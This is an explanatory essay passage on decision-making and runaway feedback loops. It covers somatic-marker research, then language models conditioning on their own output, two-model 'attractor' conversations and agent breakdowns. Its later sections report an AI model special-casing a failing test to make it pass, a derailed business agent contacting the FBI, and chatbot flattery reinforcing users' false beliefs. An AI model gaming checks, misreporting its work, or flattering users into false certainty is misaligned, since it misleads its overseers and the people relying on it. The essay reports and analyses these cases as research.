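Antoine Bechara, then a postdoctoral researcher with Damasio, designed a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce the patients' everyday trouble in the laboratory. The player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from four decks, without knowing that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card pays $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D, but some cards also carry a penalty. Over ten cards from one deck, the penalties total $1,250 in A or B and $250 in C or D, so the player loses $250 overall with A or B and gains $250 with C or D.

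*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the cards in their original order. Adding them up gives the running total for a player who draws from a single deck:

| Deck | After 2 cards | After 4 cards | After 8 cards | After 9 cards | After 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $250 | $150 | $0 | −$250 |
| B | $200 | $400 | $800 | −$350 | −$250 |
| C | $100 | $150 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
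| D | $100 | $200 | $400 | $450 | $250 |

For eight cards deck B looks wonderful. The ninth carries a penalty of $1,250.

In a 1994 study by Bechara and colleagues, 44 healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage played the card game. The healthy players tried all the decks, began to favour the good ones, and settled on them by about halfway through. The patients kept drawing mainly from the bad decks, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. In a later version, the penalties came first and the rewards were unpredictable, and the patients still chose badly. Damasio takes this as evidence that they were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad, rather than unusually greedy for rewards or indifferent to punishment.

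The researchers then measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats even slightly. Healthy players began to show a response in the four seconds or so before choosing from a bad deck, and it grew as the game went on. The patients showed normal responses after they lost money, but none in anticipation. According to *Sweating the small stuff* (2019), people with damage to both amygdalae, structures deep in the brain that help trigger emotional responses, also cannot develop this anticipatory signal.

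A separate experiment ruled out a simple fault in the patients' ability to sweat. Their skin responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, but not to pictures of mutilation or disaster. They could still describe the pictures and say why they were horrible. The researchers had chosen these patients because they had both the brain damage and a record of bad decisions in daily life, so the experiment can't show how many people with the same damage make good decisions.

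In a study published in *Science* in 1997, the group regularly interrupted the game to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. Before the healthy players could say which decks were bad, they appeared to sweat ahead of bad choices and to start avoiding them. Three of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

### What the players knew

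The 1997 result depends on how well the questions brought out what players knew, and the questions were very broad. The researchers asked players to say everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. A player with a tentative idea might well have kept it to himself.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students much more specific questions, after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The students rated each deck and named the one they would keep if they could have only one. They also estimated how much each deck paid, how often it carried a penalty, and how large the average penalty was. From these estimates Maia and McClelland calculated what each student should expect to gain per card:

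expected result = payment − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty

A student who thinks deck B pays $100 on every card and costs $1,250 on one card in ten should expect to lose an average of $25 per card (100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25).

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average result for that player so far. They did this because players can judge the decks only from their own experience, and early in the game the decks that lose in the long run are still ahead, as the table shows.

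At every interruption, most students knew enough to pick a good deck, and their answers tended to show this more reliably than their choices did. Almost everyone who chose well could also say which deck was better. Each of the two questions about preference had only four exceptions, two from a student who seemed to choose at random and two from early in the game. Most of those who chose well also gave estimates that justified their choice. Another 20 students answered the original questions, and their results resembled those of 1997, which suggests that the new questions brought out knowledge the old ones missed.

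This undermines the claim that bodily signals come before conscious knowledge. As Maia and McClelland acknowledge, it doesn't show that the students' conscious knowledge caused their choices. Knowledge and choice could both draw on the same memories, or come from partly separate processes. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the experiment, without patients or skin conductance measurements. Those omissions did limit what the repeat could test, but the original claim was about the order in which bodily signals and knowledge appear, and Maia and McClelland found the knowledge earlier by asking better questions.

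A later review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, says the hypothesis allows for conscious thought but holds that emotion comes first and contributes to explicit knowledge. This position is reasonable for decisions in general, but the card game may be a poor test of it. Players can take as long as they like and see every result as a number, which is rarely true of people choosing a husband or a business partner.

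The sweating is also ambiguous. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable results, so players may sweat because a choice is risky rather than because it is bad. Maia and McClelland describe a version by Tomb and colleagues (2002) in which the good decks had the more variable results. Players sweated more before choosing the good decks, but chose them anyway. Damasio's group suggested that in this version the sweating marked the good decks as attractive. That is possible, but players would then need another signal to tell whether sweating meant attraction or warning, and as of 2004 Maia and McClelland knew of no evidence of one.

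### Giving up on a deck that used to pay

The running totals offer a possible explanation for the patients' losses. To play well, a person has to abandon a deck that has been the best one. Maia and McClelland suggest that people with ventromedial damage form the early preference for that deck normally but have trouble overcoming it.

Reversal learning tests whether people change their choices when the rewards change. One of two patterns earns points until the experimenter, without warning, makes the other one earn them instead. In an early study by Edmund Rolls and colleagues (1994), people with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could say that the rule had changed, yet kept responding as before. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that people whose damage was confined to the ventromedial region also had trouble with the reversal, though they learned the first rule normally. In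 both studies, those who did worse at reversals also had more trouble in daily life.

Fellows and Farah reordered the cards in the gambling task so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, but kept the payments and penalties the same. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. If they had lacked any sense of long-term consequences, the reordering should not have helped them. Maia and McClelland add that the game has no delayed consequences, since each penalty comes with the card that causes it.

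These patients receive corrective feedback and can even report it, but it has too little effect on what they do next. Hill's lost hunter had a similar problem without brain damage. Elliot's success at the Wisconsin test complicates the explanation, because that test also requires switching rules. The difference may be that the Wisconsin test changes which feature to sort by, while a reversal changes which option is worth having. If so, the damaged region does deal with value, as the hypothesis says, though its role may have more to do with updating values than with bodily states.

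Fellows and Farah also found that people with damage higher up on the outer side of the frontal lobes did badly at the card game. Bechara's group had claimed a double dissociation between decision-making and working memory, meaning that damage in one place impairs the first but not the second, and damage in another does the reverse. Researchers look for this pattern when they want to assign a function to a brain region. If damage to areas that support working memory also impairs performance on the card game, a bad score no longer points specifically to missing markers.

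Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, in *The somatic marker hypothesis* (2006), note that support for the hypothesis comes largely from this one task. They add that many healthy people do badly on it, so it is hard to treat a low score as a sign of damage. Maia and McClelland similarly think that critics haven't disproved the hypothesis but have weakened nearly every argument for it.

### When the body reports less

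The card game can't easily separate emotion from knowledge, but researchers can also test the body's role by checking whether people with weak bodily signals choose badly.

Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease in which the nerves that regulate heart rate, blood pressure and sweating degenerate, so a frightening thought no longer makes the heart race as it should. In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses*, Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004) gave the gambling task to people with this disease and found no impairment. In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, North and O'Carroll (2001) tested people with injuries high in the spinal cord, which block most of the signals that the cord carries up from the body. These patients also played about as well as healthy people.

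Neither group had lost all contact with the body. In autonomic failure, the muscles, face and breathing still react to emotion, and the brain still senses these reactions. After a spinal injury, the vagus nerve still carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, because it reaches the brain without passing through the spinal cord. Hormones still reach the brain through the blood, and the face has its own nerves. Both groups could use the as-if loop, and most of them had spent decades with normal feedback before they lost it.

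These results count against the idea that people need a full set of bodily reactions at every decision. They fit the looser idea that the brain can use a stored or simulated version of those reactions. But the game's weaknesses apply here too. If healthy players can win by working out which decks pay, people with weak bodily signals can too, so their good scores don't show how they would manage without markers in a situation they couldn't work out. A better test would use decisions too fast or too complicated for conscious calculation, and would compare people who lost bodily feedback early in life with people who lost it late.

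### When emotion makes judgment worse

Damasio never claimed that more emotion means better reasoning. The patient who took half an hour to choose an appointment date had driven to the laboratory the day before on icy roads. A woman ahead of him skidded, braked in panic and went into a ditch. He drove calmly over the same patch, following the correct procedure for ice, and later described the incident without alarm. Damasio thinks most people would have had to stop themselves from braking.

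Shiv, Loewenstein, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues turned this into an experiment in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005). Each participant started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round they could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that returned $2.50 or nothing. A bet returns $1.25 on average, so the best policy is to bet every time, which carries only about a 13% chance of ending with less than $20.

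| Group | Rounds in which they bet | Rounds in which they bet after losing a bet | Average final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people with damage to emotion-related areas | 84% | 85% | $25.70 |
| 19 healthy people | 58% | 41% | $22.80 |
| 7 people with damage elsewhere in the brain | 61% | 37% | $20.07 |

The healthy participants became cautious after a loss, although one coin toss doesn't affect the next. The patients with damage to emotion-related areas kept betting and made more money.

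Much the same indifference to losses makes people lose at the card game. A penalty there is evidence about the deck, so a player should respond to it, but a loss in the coin game is evidence of nothing, and a player who responds is correcting an error that doesn't exist. Emotion, like hunger, can correct an error only if it varies with that error, and a reasoner can't tell from the feeling alone whether it does.

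Feedback from the body can also make an emotion escalate. In *A Cognitive Approach to Panic* (1986), the psychologist David Clark argued that panic attacks arise when people interpret harmless bodily sensations as signs of disaster. For example, someone notices their heart pounding, thinks a heart attack is starting and becomes afraid. The fear makes their heart pound harder, which seems to confirm that they are having a heart attack.

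The loop has two stages, so its gain is the product of two factors. In an invented example, each unit of pounding produces 1.5 units of fear, and each unit of fear produces 0.8 units of pounding. The gain is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the panic grows. If the person learns to think "that was the coffee" and each unit of pounding then produces only 0.5 units of fear, the gain falls to 0.4 and the panic fades. This is why, on Clark's account, a change of interpretation can stop the cycle even if the heart stays as excitable as before. Real attacks also end without such a change, usually within minutes, because there is a limit to how hard a heart can pound.

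Panic is hard to reconcile with the idea that bodily feedback keeps reasoning in touch with reality. The person feels a physical signal that they can't argue away, from an organ they need to survive. The sensation is accurate, since the heart is pounding, but the person misinterprets it, and more of the same signal makes the misinterpretation worse. An electrocardiogram can correct this because it measures the heart's activity rather than the person's fear.

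### People cut off from outside input

Another way to study what keeps thinking stable is to reduce what people sense of the outside world, without intervening directly in their bodies or emotions. At McGill University in the 1950s, Bexton, Heron and Scott paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small lit room for as long as they could stand it, with breaks for meals and the toilet. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs limited touch, and a foam pillow and a humming fan masked sounds. The researchers report in *Effects of decreased variation in the sensory environment* (1954) that most of the students quit after two or three days.

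Many of the students had planned to use the time to think about their studies, but they couldn't concentrate and their minds drifted. They did worse on some tests of reasoning, and a number of them saw things that weren't there, from simple patterns to whole scenes. Their hearts, stomachs and emotions were working throughout, which suggests that internal signals alone aren't enough to keep human thinking steady.

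Participants' expectation of feeling strange may explain part of the result. Orne and Scheibe (1964) put students in an ordinary room for a few hours. Half of them first signed a release form and saw a "panic button". These students reported more of the typical effects of sensory deprivation than the others, who had been told they were only there for comparison.

The McGill students had also lost variety, company, any sense of the time and chances to find out that they were wrong, all at once. The study therefore supports the idea that people rely on outside input to keep their thoughts in order, but it doesn't establish that they rely on correction in particular. To test that, an experimenter could give one group a varied stream of unrelated pictures and speech, and another group replies to what they had been thinking.

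### From brains to machines

The human evidence supports a narrower claim than either view requires. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal region harms people's decisions about their own lives even when their intelligence is intact, and it makes them slow to abandon a choice that is no longer rewarded. The region probably helps to keep track of what things are worth. There is no proof that it does this through bodily states, and people who receive much less bodily feedback than usual can still play the card game well. In other settings, strong feelings or bodily sensations lead healthy people to make mistakes.

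Little of this carries over automatically to machines, as a simple program shows. The program has no body and nothing that anyone would call a feeling. It keeps one estimate for each deck, starting at $0, and after every card it moves that deck's estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. After eight cards from deck B, the estimate is about $57, and the ninth card lowers it to about −$64. After ten cards from each deck, the estimates are roughly −$32 for A, −$47 for B, $14 for C and $8 for D, so the program ranks the two good decks first.

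The game requires some way of learning from losses, but this can be done by different means, including a brain, a program or written arithmetic. The program only estimates value, so defenders of the value signal have some reason to cite it as support. But a student could reach the same ranking by adding up the results on paper.

Elliot's brain had developed with emotion, so his injury can't show what a differently built system needs. His case leaves open whether a machine that reasons about people and plans needs a part that does the same job as the tissue he lost, and what that part would have to be made of.

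Patients who manage with little bodily feedback don't prove that an AI system can do without it, because their brains developed in working bodies and they may still draw on what they learned then. A system that never had a body might have acquired the same habits from text, or might lack them. Finding out requires experiments on AI systems.

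## What happens when language models run on their own output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to give each possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats this with the longer text. Engineers call such a model autoregressive. The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that little else carries over from one step to the next. The model has no hidden store with a slot for "John" or "the banana". If it uses concepts or strategies, it has to work them out again from the text at every step.

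Each word a language model writes helps determine the words that follow. If it writes 48 instead of 84 halfway through adding up a bill, the later sums start from 48. A topic can persist in the same way, and so can a tone, because in human writing one gushing sentence often follows another. This is usually useful, for example in keeping a character's name the same throughout a long story, but it causes trouble when the text contains something the model should drop.

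### The (1 − e)^n argument

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued since 2023 that this way of writing dooms language models. Let *e* be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun's slide calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he adds that training can reduce *e* but can't eliminate the problem.

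LeCun presented the argument in his opening statement for a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding, but the formula has no term for sensory input. It would also apply to a robot that acted step by step and never corrected its mistakes, but not to a text-only model that did correct them.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula assumes the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever has happened before, and that a single error ruins the whole task. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun has acknowledged that the first assumption, independence, is a strong one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems behave as the formula predicts when something checks their work.

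Correcting errors makes a large difference. In the table, *e* stays at 0.01, and the model is assumed to correct some share of its errors before they do damage.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance that 100 steps are right | Chance that 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The chance of success still falls towards zero as the task gets longer, because some errors can't be repaired. But it falls much more slowly, and it stops falling if the model can always eventually recover from an error. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per step of going off track and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of noticing and returning. In the long run it is off track 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, of the time, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million. This helps only if returning undoes the damage, and some actions, such as sending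 an email, can't be undone.

The formula also says something about how quickly models can improve. Sinha and colleagues turn it round to find the number of steps *H* that a model with accuracy *p* per step can complete with a success rate of *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete a task of about 693 steps at the same rate. So an improvement of less than one percentage point on a short test lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. LeCun uses this algebra to argue that language models are doomed, but Sinha and colleagues see it as a reason to keep improving them.

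If the error rate *e* were 1% per token and every error made the answer wrong, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time. Models do better than this in everyday use, which suggests that *e* is well below 1% or that many errors are harmless. Many sentences can express the same correct answer, so an odd choice of word rarely makes the answer wrong.

### Errors that lead to more errors

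If a model's errors aren't independent, an early mistake could make later ones less likely, because the model learns from it, or more likely. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues needed a task so simple that a model's failures couldn't come from bad planning or missing knowledge.

One experiment tested how well seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families could keep a running total. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it was given one word, and had to look up the word's number and add it to the total. The models were told to answer immediately, without writing out any working. All but the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of a perfect record after 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not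 have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline was not just earlier errors carried forward. Models might get worse as the conversation gets longer, whatever it contains, or because it contains their own errors.

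To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of errors in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict likely text, because another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a page of wrong sums.

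Larger models were better at the task overall, but they were no less prone to self-conditioning. The experiment shows that errors lead to more errors, but the total grows without limit, until nearly every answer is wrong, only if each error causes at least one more on average. If each error causes half an error on average, one mistake leads to a total of two, including the first (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If each causes 0.9 of an error, the total is ten.

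In reasoning models, however, which write out their working before they answer, earlier mistakes did not make further ones more likely. These models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four additions at once without writing out its working, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These are models from 2025.

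Reasoning models also run on their own output, and they produce much more of it, but they probably use it differently. A model that writes out "the total was 212, the word is worth −40" can work from those figures instead of imitating the pattern of its earlier answers. Developers also reward reasoning models for correct results during training, which may make them less prone to continue a bad pattern merely because it is likely. Under either explanation, the remedy worked without a body or an added emotional signal. But recovery was easy in this task because the numbers were always in the model's context and each step had one right answer.

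### Two copies with nothing to do

Unlike a sum, an open-ended conversation may have no right answer, so researchers look at how the conversation develops. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), a report published with the models, describes conversations between two copies of Opus 4 that were given instructions such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji, or silence shown as blank space. In a sample of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it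 did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

The 90% figure in the system card applies only to the talk of consciousness, though others have since quoted it for the whole progression from philosophy to symbols. The pattern was much less common when the model had a job or a role, but in automated tests of this kind the model still reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one interaction, an auditor tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the model began by describing a criminal network with dead drops and cryptocurrency and ended with "The gateless gate stands open."

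Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to games of Chinese whispers with AI art, which tend to end in racial caricature. It proposes that a small bias grows with each pass. If Claude leans slightly towards warm, spiritual talk, each copy's reply would lean that way a little more than the message it received. This would be a loop with a gain above 1, although nobody has measured the gain.

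The pattern changed with later models. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic reports 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. These are some of the ways in which they ended:

| Model | How conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Affirmations in capitals, infinity signs and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
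| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Anthropic found no spiritual bliss in any Claude model from the 4.5 generation onwards, but *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers ran five 60-message conversations with each of six models, and 21 of the 30 conversations reached spiritual bliss. They also tested a seventh model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B usually settled into this state, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

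The two results may differ because the teams counted different things as bliss. Anthropic describes ecstatic capitals and symbols. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a language model sort the stages of each conversation, and counted both spiritual talk and "symbolic compression" as bliss. An exchange that had dwindled to single emoji could therefore count as bliss in one study but not in the other. Both studies support the idea that models left alone with a copy of themselves tend to settle into a narrow range of behaviour, though the spiritual content seems less general.

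Settling into such a state can affect what a model does afterwards. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed a finished conversation before harmful requests, models that had often complied with such requests gave safe answers more often. The improvement was greater after blissful conversations, but these came mostly from different models than the other conversations did, so bliss may not explain the difference. A conversation about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

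### Growth and narrowing

These conversations grow at first, as a runaway loop does, but then converge to a narrow pattern instead of continuing to grow. For example, if warmth is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 and each reply is 20% warmer than the last, a conversation that starts at 1 reaches 6.2 after ten replies and the top of the scale after thirteen. From then on it can't get any warmer, and every reply is much like the one before.

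A model's output can also converge without becoming more extreme. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which a model paraphrased a text, then repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The text ended up alternating between two versions.

A damper that makes each reply a little calmer can stop growth if it acts early enough, but it won't break a loop that has settled into repetition. Breaking that loop requires giving the model something new to work on or allowing it to stop.

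In Anthropic's experiments, copies of Opus 4 that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the emoji or the silence. Mythos Preview seems to have got stuck because it had no way to end the conversation. In one case, two copies wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. Each promised to let the other have the last word, but the software required a reply to every message, where two people would have hung up. Simon's point that each mental routine needs a rule for when to stop also applies to conversations.

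Having another party in the conversation doesn't help if its messages give the model nothing to correct or respond to, because the model then has only its own output to build on. Anthropic also tested what happens when a user repeatedly types only "hi". Mythos Preview typically spent about seven turns noticing the pattern and then invented a story, a newsletter or a set of fun facts, which grew more elaborate for 50 to 100 turns. One story followed eleven animals from "Hi-topia" against the villain "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies usually shrank to an emoji or a "hi".

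### Where different models settle

Ko and Geiping looked at whether models settle in debates, where they have a subject to discuss. They chose 20 controversial topics and had two models argue for 20 turns, one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The two were sometimes copies of the same model and sometimes different models. The abstract gives the number of models as seven, but the methods section lists ten, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Qwen.

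To compare the conversations, Ko and Geiping used a program that turns each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content get similar numbers. They then subtracted the average for each topic, which left differences in how the models talked. Debates between copies of the same model started in much the same place for every model, then drifted apart, and each model ended in its own region. The distance from each model's region to the nearest other region was greater than the spread of that model's own end points. The pattern held when they removed the opposing roles and when they repeated some of the debates.

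Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted towards comments on the conversation itself, such as "The conversation was real and constrained." Grok 4.1 argued and rebutted the most. When different models debated each other, they usually ended closer together than their debates with copies of themselves would suggest, by about 24% on average, but they didn't move equally. Haiku moved least towards its partners and pulled them towards its own habits, while GPT-4.1 nano moved the most.

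Ko and Geiping asked language models for their positions after every turn and found that models talking to themselves did not consistently move further in the direction they already leaned, contrary to what a simple theory of amplification predicts. Without assigned sides, each model settled on its own position and stayed there. In mixed debates, some models moved towards the centre, some changed sides, and Grok kept its position. Much of the convergence was in style, so a conversation can become very predictable without the opinions in it becoming extreme.

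The evidence doesn't quite establish that these regions are attractors. Runs that end in the same region may have been heading there from the start. Testing for an attractor also requires deliberately moving a conversation out of the region and checking whether it returns.

### Pushing a loop out of its pattern

In most of the experiments in Kaplanski's *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini continued a text for 30 steps, with each output fed back in as input. At some point, Kaplanski inserted text that looked like a natural continuation but led in a different direction, then compared the ending with that of an undisturbed run from the same prompt.

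Inserting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, was enough to give half of the runs a different kind of ending from their undisturbed counterparts. Two undisturbed runs also ended differently about 35% of the time, because the model picks its words partly at random. Larger insertions raised the share of runs that ended differently to about 67% at most, so the insertions themselves accounted for at most about 32 percentage points.

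Whether the change lasted depended on how much of the earlier text was in the model's input. In one version, the input included only the latest 12,000 characters. Even with a 400-token insertion, only about 36% of those runs ended outside their original pattern, and about 16% were still in the pattern that the insertion had moved them to. In another version, the input included the whole history. About half of those runs ended outside their original pattern with a 400-token insertion, and 75–80% did with 1,500 tokens.

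The loop with the short memory was harder to divert permanently, mainly because the inserted text had usually dropped out of its memory before the final step. Corrections can be lost in the same way. If a user tells an agent early in a long job that the delivery hasn't arrived, and the software later trims that message, the agent may go back to assuming that it has.

Repeating the message may not solve this. In the loops with a full history, large insertions that repeated one passage produced lasting escape in 54–58% of runs, versus 74–79% for insertions that combined different passages. Kaplanski suggests that the model recovers more easily from repeated text. The inserted passages were disruptions rather than corrections, so this is only weak evidence about reminders.

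A second kind of loop kept no history, and each output replaced the text before it. Nearly all of these loops seemed to switch when Kaplanski inserted something, but only because the insertion had overwritten all the text the model was working from. When the model saw the insertion once but the insertion didn't replace the existing text, 12–32% switched. The study is a single-author preprint about small models from one company, so its exact figures may not apply to other models. Still, anyone who reports that a loop is easy to disrupt should first check how often it changes course without an insertion.

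### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each agent worked in cycles, ending each one with a note to itself that became the input for the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

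The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and carried it out. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, chose projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time. Grok 4 did something different in each of its three runs. Some models may have been consistent partly because Szeider kept the randomness of their output low.

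One o3 agent read about how ants find routes by following scent trails, and proposed adding a second scent that warns others away. It wrote the idea up as an algorithm, worked out when it would be stable, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so in the last cycle it traced through the code by hand and found four bugs. The agent had found faults in its own output without a body and with very little outside help, though it may have missed others, since nobody ran the program.

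Ten cycles is a short run, and Anthropic's conversations suggest what may happen in a longer one. Mythos Preview and other models sometimes began by inventing a small task to do together, but the conversations lost that structure within a few turns. A plan saved in notes may last longer than one kept only in the conversation.

### Agents stuck at work

The model that derailed while running a vending-machine business and complained to the FBI had a task, a running cost and tools for checking the stock. But as in the "hi" conversations, it kept receiving outside messages that contained no new information. The software repeatedly prompted the model to continue, and each time it continued from its own account of a closed business and an ongoing crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the point at which a model's memory filled up. That counts against the idea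 that the model had simply forgotten its instructions. It fits self-conditioning, although nobody tested this by rewriting the model's history.

Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from its crisis without any new signal from the world. It recovered when it attended to a date that had been in an old email the whole time. A loop can therefore persist even when the information needed to correct it is already available, as it was for the lost hunter crossing the highway.

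Some newer models have run the simulated business for a full year and made a large profit, which shows that an agent can now work through a very long series of its own outputs without collapsing. But some of that profit may come from better business sense.

Reports from people who programmed with Mythos Preview are more relevant. Testers who knew earlier models well said those models would acknowledge a pattern of mistakes and then immediately repeat it, whereas Mythos Preview corrected its behavior. When one of its helper agents returned wrong information, it worked out why and fixed the cause instead of trying again. Engineers who maintain live systems were less satisfied. They found that it often mistook correlation for causation and couldn't switch to other explanations, so they still could not leave it unsupervised with a live system. These are all impressions that Anthropic collected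 about its own model.

Agents can also get out of a loop without getting any closer to a correct solution. The Claude 4 system card describes a coding task in which Opus 4 kept failing the same test. The model wrote "I'm getting confused", added a special case that returned the number the test expected, and called this a hack.

### When a person is part of the loop

Heylighen worries that chatbot flattery can lead a person and a chatbot to reinforce an unrealistic belief, sometimes to the point of psychosis. In these conversations, the chatbot's output passes through the mind of someone with a body and emotions before it comes back, which suggests that having them is not enough to keep reasoning on course.

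Chatbots can easily reflect a user's beliefs back to them. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the research group Eleos AI interviewed it about its moral status. By default it expressed uncertainty, but simple changes to the prompt could lead it to claim that it was a person and had been hiding the truth, or to dismiss the idea and call itself a pattern-matching system. A user who hints at a suspicion that a conscious being is trapped in the machine may therefore get a reply that seems to confirm it.

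Flattery can mislead even a careful thinker. Suppose a user thinks her new theory is 55% likely to be right. She believes the chatbot's verdicts are correct 80% of the time, so she multiplies her odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 each time it says the theory is right. In fact, the chatbot always agrees with whichever way she is leaning. After one reply she is 83% sure, after two 95%, and after three almost 99%. Had she started at 45%, three replies would have convinced her that the theory was wrong. The replies added no information because they only repeated her own opinion, which she counted as new evidence each time.

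She mistakenly treats the chatbot's agreement as an independent check, though her calculations are correct. Knowing about the flattery would help a good deal. For example, a chatbot that agrees automatically half the time and otherwise gives its honest verdict will agree with a false theory in about six replies out of ten. If she starts out thinking the theory is 10% likely and takes every reply at face value, those ten replies raise her confidence to 64%. If she knows how often the chatbot flatters her, each agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, while each objection still divides them by 4, and the same ten replies lower her confidence to 0.5%.

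Users don't know how often a chatbot flatters them. Repeated answers from one chatbot also share the same biases, so ten of them are much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

A chatbot can contribute to such a spiral without saying anything false. Suppose ten facts bear on a user's theory. Three support it, each doubling the odds that it is true, and seven count against it, each halving them. A user who starts out 10% confident in the theory and learns all ten facts should end up below 1%. If the chatbot mentions only the three favourable ones, she ends up at 47%. Preventing chatbots from making things up would therefore not be enough to prevent these spirals.

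In each of these examples, the belief levels off because it can't go beyond certainty, but its effect on the person's actions may keep growing. Once she is sure, she may stop showing the theory to anyone who might object, which removes the checks that could have led her to reconsider.

The examples leave out the chatbot's behaviour, which may also shift over time. Ko and Geiping cite Liu and colleagues, who found that the loss of accuracy from flattery built up over several turns, and Lu and colleagues, who found that models drifted away from their usual assistant character, particularly in conversations with vulnerable users or about the models themselves. They also cite research on mutual influence, in which people's opinions moved less than the models' output did. This is somewhat reassuring, but a chatbot that moves a long way towards a person's view may still leave that person more certain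 of it, even if the view itself barely changes.

Talking with an AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that such conversations durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The people in that study had bodies and emotions too, but the AI was there to argue against the belief.

The imaginary user in the calculations has no body or feelings, so a spiral doesn't require them. Heylighen's cases involved real people, so bodies and feelings don't reliably prevent spirals either. Emotion may have driven some of these conversations, since people enjoy having their ideas praised. Still, reports of spirals leave out people who ended the conversation early because they got hungry, bored or uneasy, and nobody knows how many did.

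## Which outside signals stop errors from growing

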